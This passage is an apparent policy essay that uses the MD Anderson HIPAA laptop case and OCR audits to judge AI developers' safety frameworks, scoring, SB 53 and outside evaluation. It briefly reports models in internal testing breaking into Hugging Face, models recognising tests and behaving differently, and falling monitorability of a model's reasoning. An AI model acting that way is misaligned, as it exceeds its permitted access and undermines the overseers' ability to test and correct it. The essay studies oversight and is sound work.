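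**Inconsistent enforcement.** A burglar stole an unencrypted laptop containing data on more than 33,000 patients from an employee of another hospital, Cedars-Sinai. HHS investigated and imposed no penalty. The administrative law judge had refused to compare the cases, partly because public announcements leave out many of the facts. But the court held that an agency must treat like cases alike or explain the difference, and HHS had offered no explanation. Oldham wrote that an agency could otherwise let off its friends and punish its enemies while insisting that every case is unique.

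**The amount.** Congress had capped penalties at this level of blame at $100,000 a year for each requirement, and HHS had used a cap of $1.5 million. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000. The cap accounts for that figure exactly:

- Failure to encrypt: $100,000 for 2011, $100,000 for 2012 and $50,000 for the 25 days in 2013
- Disclosure: $100,000 for 2012 and $100,000 for 2013

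The last two reasons are the most persuasive, because HHS itself stopped defending the penalty amount and had no written reason for treating two similar thefts so differently.

The court's reasoning on encryption is weaker. An organisation that misses three drives out of a million is a poor comparison for a hospital that had not started mass encryption of its laptops when the penalty period began. Staff also did not receive the encrypted thumb drives, which the court counted as part of the encryption mechanism, until September 2012, about eighteen months into that period. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The False Dilemmas of the Fifth Circuit’s HIPAA Ruling* objects that such "black and white reasoning" destroys the flexibility the Security Rule rests on. The ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, but any organisation facing a similar fine can cite it.

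### A mechanism or a result

For someone drafting a law, the lesson is that a duty to have a mechanism differs from a duty to achieve a result. Applied to the 200 laptops, the two duties give very different answers:

- "Have a mechanism to encrypt laptops." A hospital could comply with a written policy and some free software, even if 150 laptops remained unencrypted.
- "Keep no patient data on an unencrypted laptop." A hospital would break this rule if one nurse turned off the encryption on one laptop.

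A rule can state how much failure it allows. For example, it could require a hospital to encrypt 98% of its listed laptops by a set date, and to encrypt or withdraw any other laptop within 30 days of finding it unencrypted. An auditor could check compliance, and a single mistake would not violate the rule.

The Security Rule's risk management clause suited OCR's case better, because a policy that leaves thousands of laptops unencrypted does not obviously reduce the risk to a reasonable level. OCR did not charge MD Anderson under this clause. Such a charge might have failed, because "reasonable" is open to argument, but the hospital's own rankings would have been strong evidence that the risk remained high.

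### If the model can do X, we will do Y first

AI developers often write their plans as conditional commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will put a particular safeguard in place before going further. A complete commitment needs a capability threshold, a way of testing for it, a safeguard, and a deadline for the safeguard, such as the model's release. It also needs a promise to wait if the safeguard is late. Otherwise, a developer can miss its own deadline, release the model anyway and call the safeguard a work in progress.

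A team can decide more honestly which safeguards it needs a year before launch, when nobody knows the test result and no product depends on the answer. If the team must choose between adding a safeguard and launching next week, it has a strong reason to judge its existing safeguards good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains commitments of this kind. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve existing protections once a model crosses CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), limits on who can get exemptions, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards.

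For models past CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic promises to extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early. If Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be past CB-2, version 3.4 would have required the company to add safeguards but not to stop.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The table shows who holds which powers under version 3.4. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors.

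| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a risk report is adequate, and whether development or release goes ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They receive the decision afterwards |
| The same, when the argument depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both must approve the report |
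| Who reviews a risk report from outside | Anthropic | The board gives advice; the trust must approve |
| Changing the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | The board approves, after consulting the trust |

The policy gives neither the board nor the trust a procedure for overruling an ordinary decision to go ahead, though a board can always replace its chief executive. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but the review may come after the release. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. A hospital would have a similar arrangement if the managers who wanted to use the laptops also decided whether the laptops were safe enough.

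Anthropic has some checks on these two people. It promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who may notice a bad argument. Staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the officer. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay development and release in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

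1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

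If three developers are a few months apart and one of them has weak safeguards, neither situation applies, so Anthropic has no commitment to wait. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it would be making that decision when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

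### The change in version 3.0

Anthropic's original commitment was firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the September 2023 policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it fell short.

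Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February. This version separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. For novel weapons, for example, Anthropic thinks an adequate safety case would probably need security around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, but it includes this in the recommendations and not in its own plan for that threshold.

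Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be more dangerous than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it made the change, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

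In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot keep one.

Anthropic's reason is a strong one, because a pause by one company does little if its rivals train an equally dangerous model a month later. But the risk of being overtaken was obvious in 2023, and if Anthropic meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have written that into the policy at the start. A conditional commitment is also most useful when it is hard to keep. Version 3.0 removed the promise for the case in which it would probably have been hardest to keep, before anyone could see whether Anthropic would keep it.

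The comparison with MD Anderson partly favours Anthropic. The hospital let its project lapse without recording why the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic published its change and gave reasons, and it must now explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is close to a signed acceptance of risk. However, most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in whether Anthropic accepts that risk.

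The new policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", but outsiders can check them. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two, including the launch of several ambitious security research projects. Grading itself in public gives the company some reason to make progress, but missing a goal does not stop a release.

### What SB 53 adds

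California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. How much the developer must do depends on what it wrote in the framework.

A duty like this would have suited the MD Anderson case. The hospital's manual had required encryption on portable media since 2006, so HHS could have cited the manual instead of arguing about "a mechanism". But the duty would have been much weaker if the manual had required only "a process for considering encryption", and the same is true of a developer's framework.

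The act also may not apply to a developer's best-known safety document. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would violate the duty to comply only if the compliance framework contained the same promise. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements is broader, because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It might cover a promise that the company never meant to keep, but probably not one that it openly withdrew.

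A developer can also change the framework, subject to the 30-day publication rule that Mayer Brown (2025) summarises. The act does not require outside approval for the change or require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording and publish the change weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter about timing, since the company promises to publish each new version by the date it takes effect.

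When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". That seems right, though a change could go undisclosed for up to 30 days. Developers can still abandon their commitments openly, and the main consequence is criticism.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others adjusted the rules to fit what the company was doing. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

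Changing a definition can also change the commitments that depend on it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, which it uses to decide which models are "highly capable". One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the overall rate of AI progress. Under the revised wording, it does not count if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate and AI tools kept it at normal, because overall progress has not accelerated, even though the tools doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the two commitments to delay depend on the same threshold, so the revision also affects when they apply.

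An amendment is less suspicious when it is made before anyone tests the next model than when it follows an awkward result. New evidence about the risk is also a better justification than the difficulty of meeting the old rule. Similarly, Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal in its roadmap just because it cannot reach it.

### Follow one finding

Anyone with access to an organisation's records can test this link in an hour or two:

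1. Pick one serious finding, preferably one that would be expensive to act on.
2. Find the decision it should have affected, such as a purchase or a release date, and check that the finding came first.
3. Look for the owner, the deadline and the money.
4. Ask for proof of completion from somebody other than the owner.
5. If nothing changed, find out who accepted the risk and why. Check whether the organisation changed its own rule instead.

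One finding cannot represent a whole assessment, so the reader should choose which one to examine rather than accept the organisation's best example. For an AI developer, a good choice is a test result close to a capability threshold. In response to that result, the developer might have delayed the release, limited it to fewer users or strengthened a filter. If it released the model on the original date with the original safeguards, it should be able to produce a document, written before the test, that shows which result would have delayed the release.

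In 2007, MD Anderson found that mobile media were a high risk. The hospital made a plan in 2008 but put the project on hold in 2009, with no laptops encrypted. A reader who traced that finding forward in 2010 could have seen the problem two years before the theft.

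## Reading published AI assessments against these tests

Outsiders can trace what happened between MD Anderson's 2007 finding and the thefts because the hospital's files became evidence in a legal case. To judge an AI developer, they usually have only its published safety framework and the report it releases with each new model. Two organisations have graded these documents systematically.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

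At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that did. Six others, including Mistral, had not published one.

The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It took its 65 criteria from a scheme that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon.

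A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one, with other scores in between. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

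Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best that anyone had achieved on every criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median. (Their summary gives 51%, because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis than their detailed results do.)

Some company has already written down each of the commitments behind the 54%, which is a good reply to anyone who says the criteria ask for the impossible. But a company could get most of the way to 54% by copying its rivals' sentences without making its models any safer, which is a weakness of the method.

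The gaps the twelve companies shared are more useful than the ranking. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often relying on words like "severe" and "acceptable". Hardly any described how they would look for kinds of risk not already on their list, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Checking only which topics a policy covers would miss these gaps. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve policies cover accountability, yet SaferAI's median score for governance was 20%.

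The low scores measure how far the frameworks are from an ideal that SaferAI helped to design and that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

Several frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy (2.2), which still contained the promise to pause. OpenAI added a new framework in May 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

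### The Summer 2026 index

The institute's index covers nine companies as a whole, not just their frameworks, using 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

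| Company | SaferAI score for its framework (2025) | Index grade for safety frameworks (2026) | Index grade overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Of the four companies that SaferAI did not score, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

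The second and third columns are not independent, because the index takes its indicators and much of its evidence for this domain from SaferAI. The two assessments differ in their graders, dates and scales. A reader told that Anthropic's framework earned a B- will think much better of it than one told that it earned 34%.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C, although its score had slipped only from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28. Outsiders can't recalculate a result because each reviewer chose the weights and the individual grades are confidential.

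The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could assess its risks very well and still refuse to sign. With equal weights, that indicator would make up only a sixtieth of the overall grade, so it can't explain the poor marks. But the institute's views may have influenced which other indicators it chose and whom it asked to apply them.

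The panel's main complaint about safety frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios takes this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

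### Ten questions for two developers

A grade for a whole company doesn't show what a good or bad passage looks like. Applying the same questions to a few documents shows this better, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's are a natural choice because the two companies scored highest.

OpenAI's documents are its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, and the system card released with its model GPT-6 Astra in September (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's are version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July, and the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model (Anthropic, 2026).

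The two frameworks are not an exact match. OpenAI wrote its new one to meet legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when announcing the new one. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and Stelling and colleagues chose it over Anthropic's compliance framework because it is more comprehensive.

Each answer gets 0, 1 or 2 points. Zero means the company says nothing, or is so vague that it could hardly be wrong. Two means an outsider with the right evidence could tell if the answer were false. One is for anything in between.

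| Question | What earns 2 points | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which internal models are covered? | A rule that settles whether a given model is in | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Which risks are covered, and why not others? | Reasons that an expert could dispute | 2 | 1 |
| 3. What result would cross a threshold? | Tests and scores published in advance | 1 | 1 |
| 4. What do the ratings mean? | Defined words or numbers | 1 | 0 |
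| 5. Which safeguard goes with which threshold? | A named safeguard and the standard it must meet | 0 | 2 |
| 6. Will the company wait if a safeguard is late? | A promise with clear conditions | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Did a finding change this release? | A dated finding, then a visible change | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Who accepts the remaining risk? | A named post and a published reason | 1 | 2 |
| 9. What reopens the assessment? | Named events and a maximum interval | 2 | 1 |
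| 10. Can readers see what changed in the framework? | The changes, published by the day they apply | 1 | 2 |
| **Total out of 20** | | **12** | **13** |

### Scope and rating

OpenAI applies its process to models it has released and "in some cases internally", where a model might get around human oversight, but it doesn't say which cases. Two months after it published that wording, two models that it was only testing broke into Hugging Face, and the framework didn't make clear whether it covered them. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", and an employee would know whether that was happening. Other internal models are covered only if Anthropic judges that they pose significantly more risk than earlier ones, which a strict reader might count as a weakness.

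OpenAI explains its choice of risks better. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It does less on nuclear weapons, and gives reasons specific enough for a nuclear physicist to dispute. It says that fissile material is hard to get, much of the information is secret, and the subject "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its compliance framework but not in its table of thresholds. Their absence from the table is surprising because, according to the Future of Life Institute, the company's Mythos system had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic gets one point because it also promises to publish its criteria for choosing risks in each risk report.

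Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the scores that would cross a threshold. OpenAI sets in advance the levels of performance that would suggest a model may have crossed one, but it then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

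Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which involves a doubling of the rate of progress, is the most precise in either framework. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times. Even if progress reached that rate, Anthropic would have to judge whether automation had plausibly caused much of the increase.

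Question 4 concerns the ratings. One of OpenAI's two conditions for its "Critical" level in cybersecurity is that a model must produce working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". "Many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, but a model could clearly fail to meet the condition, so the definition gets one point.

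Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models in words. A 25 June entry in the June card's change log records a correction to the summary, which had called that risk "low" when the body of the card said "very low". Anthropic listed the correction just above a repair to a broken link. If each word stood for a defined range, this mistake would have been a serious error.

Five days later, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as posing "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparison is useful, but readers have to guess how much more risk would change the rating to "low". In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, so any error in the June rating would carry over. In September, Anthropic reported more uncertainty in its assessment of the 5.1 models after disclosures of incidents. That change would be easier to interpret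 if readers knew how wide the original range was.

### Action and updating

OpenAI writes in its framework that it implements "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model. It sorts cyber risk into three tiers and describes the top one in almost the same words as the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't tie any tier to a particular safeguard. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first version of its screening programs. A tester with access could run the same attacks against the old and new filters and compare how many get through.

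Each company gets one point on waiting. OpenAI makes a broad promise that if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". But OpenAI decides what is acceptable and gives no figure, so an outsider could hardly prove that it had broken this promise. Anthropic describes the conditions in more detail, but it promises to wait only in the two situations that depend on its competitors, neither of which concerns weapons.

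The Astra release is the best example in these documents of a finding that came before an action:

- On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It said so in public the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On 3 September it released the model. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said it had therefore significantly strengthened its protections.
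- The added restrictions included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of how it uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the finding, and both dates are public. The gap doesn't prove that the finding delayed the release, because OpenAI may have planned that date all along.

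Anthropic split its June model into the open Fable and the restricted Mythos "because of the powerful capabilities of this model". The split is a real consequence, but the card contains both the reason and the decision, so a reader can't tell from it alone which came first.

OpenAI's framework says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved", but it does not say who approves it and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does promise to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants that power removed.

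Anthropic gets both points because it names the two people who decide and promises to publish their reasons, but the points don't measure the quality of the explanation. In Anthropic's risk report from the period of Claude Opus 4.6, the overall judgement of risk against benefit, the review of past decisions and the appendices all start on page 91. The section before them, on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company, runs for about four pages.

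OpenAI does well on reopening an assessment. For models covered by EU law, it will update the model report if something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risk, such as further training, new integrations or serious incidents. It will also decide every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need an update, though it can skip an update if a more capable model is less than a month away.

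OpenAI seems to have followed this rule with Astra. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", a new product that runs on the model, to the model's card. The change log describes dots as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything", which reads more like advertising than a safety document.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed. New tools, new users and incidents are not listed as triggers for a separate analysis, so they might not be covered until the next report, months later.

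On the last question, OpenAI allows itself the full 30 days that California permits for publishing a change, so it scores below Anthropic.

### How another reader might score them

The one-point difference between the totals isn't meaningful, because it depends on how partial answers are scored. OpenAI would score 6 and Anthropic 8 if partial answers got no credit, and both would score 18 if they got full credit.

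The choice of documents matters as much. Counting OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) alongside the newer document could raise the company's marks on questions 5 and 8. It would then be fair to count Anthropic's compliance framework too, which would help Anthropic on question 2. Weighting the questions differently would also change the result. A reader who cares most about whether a company will stop might count question 6 three times, which would make both companies look worse.

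The pattern of marks is more reliable than the total. On this reading, OpenAI should write down which safeguard each tier requires, and Anthropic should define "very low". A reader who disagrees with a mark can point to the sentence they read differently, but it is hard to dispute an overall grade such as a C+ that way.

Comparing a document with its predecessors can also reveal things that scoring it alone will not, such as a test that was dropped without mention. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were.

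### Candour, redaction and good writing

A candid report can look worse than an evasive one. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own card documents a measurable decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. A developer that never measured this would have no decline to report. The ten questions have the same flaw, because Anthropic's admission that it can't yet specify its tests looks like a failing, while a company that left the subject out might escape notice.

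A reader can partly correct for this by treating a missing test as worse than a bad result. Bad news also deserves more credit when it has serious consequences for the company, since admitting a small flaw is an easy way to look honest. A finding like Astra's Critical rating, for example, brings restrictions on the company's own product.

Some redaction is reasonable. Nobody should publish the questions from a bioweapons test together with the model's best answers, or explain exactly how testers got past a filter. Companies also have trade secrets about how they train their models, but protecting those probably doesn't require hiding test results. A redacted report should still show what the company tested, what it found and what it did next.

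Anthropic uses a similar standard. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. But it guarantees an outside review of a significantly redacted report only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model.

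A well-written document doesn't prove good practice either. METR's example framework is in the public domain and has placeholder sections for a company to fill in. It is meant to help, but a company could misuse it in the same way as the template manuals that HIPAA auditors received.

xAI is a plainer case. Stelling and colleagues note that it promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework came out in August without them.

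A reader can also underestimate a company's precautions, because its engineers may take some that its lawyers won't let it promise, especially now that a state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. Readers have little protection against either mistake. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful when it compiles its index, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's policy depends on trust, because the company can change the contents at any time.

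AI companies' record on earlier promises suggests that claims outsiders can't check deserve the most suspicion. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research which found that AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing their model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but they can't inspect the security around a company's weights. The HIPAA audits also found better results on duties that outsiders can easily check.

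## Checking an assessment from outside

Readers can compare a developer's published documents with each other, but to check them against what happens inside the company, somebody has to go and look or get someone who works there to talk. The table shows the main ways to do this, using the example of the hospital with 200 laptops.

| Method | What it can detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation: the hospital signs a statement that it analysed its risks | Very little, though a false statement exposes the hospital to legal action | The hospital signs without doing the work |
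| Desk audit: auditors read what the hospital sends | A missing analysis, a copied template, a plan with no dates | A consultant writes good documents about work nobody did |
| On-site inspection: auditors visit and ask questions | Laptops missing from the inventory; nurses who have never heard of the policy | The hospital prepares for the visit and shows its best ward |
| Technical test: testers examine the machines | Unencrypted disks, whatever the documents claim | The tester sees only the laptops on the hospital's list, or uses a poor tool |
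| Resident evaluator: an outsider works in the hospital for months | How managers reached a decision, and what they left out of the final document | The hospital limits what the evaluator sees or publishes, or the evaluator becomes too friendly with the staff |
| Reports from staff | Problems that managers have hidden | Staff fear dismissal, or misjudge what they have seen |

These methods reveal different faults. A technical test can show that a disk is unencrypted, but not whether the hospital overlooked the disk or decided to leave it unencrypted. A resident evaluator could find out by reading the minutes of the hospital's budget meeting.

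### Signed statements

The government programs that paid doctors and hospitals for using electronic health records relied heavily on applicants' own declarations that they had met each measure, including the security risk analysis. In a 2017 audit of the Medicare program, HHS's inspector general checked a random sample of 100 doctors and other professionals and found that 14 had not met the requirements. The inspector general estimated from this sample that Medicare had wrongly paid about $729 million out of $6.1 billion.

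Most of those declarations passed the Medicare audit, yet OCR's auditors rated about 85% of risk analyses inadequate in 2016 and 2017. The two samples differed, and the Medicare audit covered many measures besides security. But part of the gap is probably because a doctor can truthfully declare that the practice has done a risk analysis even if the analysis is poor.

A false declaration is also hard to discover from outside. In 2019 Coffey Health System, which runs a hospital in Kansas, paid $250,000 to settle a claim that it had falsely attested to doing security risk analyses for 2012 and 2013. The signed attestation gave the government grounds for a claim, but it took two former employees to bring the case, according to the US Justice Department's announcement. They used a law that gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. The settlement did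 not determine whether the hospital was liable.

A model report under California's SB 53 is mostly self-attestation too. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the report must describe the role of any third-party evaluators, but a developer can comply without using any. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of an audit requirement among the act's weaknesses. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required third-party audits, according to Lawfare.

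The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The state does receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments under the act, but the developer writes them.

### The inspector general's audit of OCR

OCR's desk audits improved on self-attestation because auditors read the documents. The HHS Office of Inspector General assessed how well the audits worked in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (November 2024). Its staff reviewed the programme from 2016 to 2020 and read 30 of the 207 audit reports, all of them on hospitals and health systems.

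OCR had a published checklist of 180 requirements, and its auditors examined eight of them. Two were the duties to analyse and manage risk, and the other six concerned privacy and breach notices. No organisation was audited on all eight. None of the eight was a physical or technical safeguard, so an auditor could read a hospital's plan to encrypt its laptops without anyone checking whether they were encrypted.

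OCR had planned to follow the desk audits with a smaller number of thorough on-site audits. It never did them, and told Congress that it lacked the money for more audits of any kind.

OCR sensibly chose those two security duties because organisations had struggled with them in the 2012 pilot. Examining them at 104 organisations was a reasonable way to learn whether risk analyses were any good. But it could not show whether patient data was safe, because a hospital with a good risk analysis would have done well even if its server room was unlocked.

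The lack of follow-up is harder to defend. OCR identified serious compliance problems at more than 70 organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, and just one of those reviews concerned the Security Rule. OCR did not require the audited organisations to correct the problems its auditors had found, or to confirm that they had corrected them.

OCR replied that the audits were voluntary and meant to help organisations, and that demanding corrections could discourage them from taking part. It also doubted it had the legal power to compel corrections. The inspector general answered that an organisation must comply with HIPAA whether or not OCR audits it.

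The auditors had told dozens of organisations by name that their security work was seriously deficient. An organisation that then did nothing had about a 96% chance of hearing no more about it, at least from the audit programme. OCR's argument would make more sense for a survey, because people answer more openly when their answers cannot hurt them.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that OCR had done no audits since 2017. OCR promised to start again in late 2024, and its website later described a round of 50 audits on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. The inspector general's public tracker lists three of the four recommendations as implemented, including the one to cover physical and technical safeguards. On 15 July 2026, the inspector general closed the fourth, on making sure organisations correct problems promptly, as unimplemented. The tracker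 contains no results from the new audits, so it can't show whether risk analyses have improved.

OCR had to choose a small sample from a vast number of clinics and contractors, but a state could audit every large frontier developer every year. With fewer organizations to audit, it could also check many more than eight requirements and return to see whether each developer had fixed the problems.

### Tests that miss known weaknesses

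Technical tests avoid the problem of good documents about bad security, but somebody has to check the testers. Shops that accept payment cards must meet the card industry's security standard, and many online shops pay an approved company to scan their websites for weaknesses. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested six scanning services on an imitation online shop they had built, in which they could switch 35 known weaknesses on and off.

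None of the six scanners fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops with major weaknesses could still get a certificate. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

The experiment can't show why the scanners did so badly. One possible reason is that the shop picks the scanner, pays for it and wants a pass, so a stricter scanner risks losing customers.

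The method would also work on AI evaluators. A regulator could give them a model with a fault deliberately trained into it, without telling them what the fault was, and see how many found it. An evaluator that misses a planted fault may also miss one that arose unintentionally.

Even a good evaluator can test the wrong version of a model. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three problems with this:

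- A model may do damage inside the company long before release.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the argument. The models responsible were still in internal testing, so even a perfect examination of the released product would have come too late.

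Testing also costs money. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's inquiry into that break-in used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, and OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This may have been the best tool available, but if the two models shared a blind spot, the investigating model could have missed the behaviour it was meant to find. Human investigators would therefore need to check a sample of its work.

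### METR inside Anthropic

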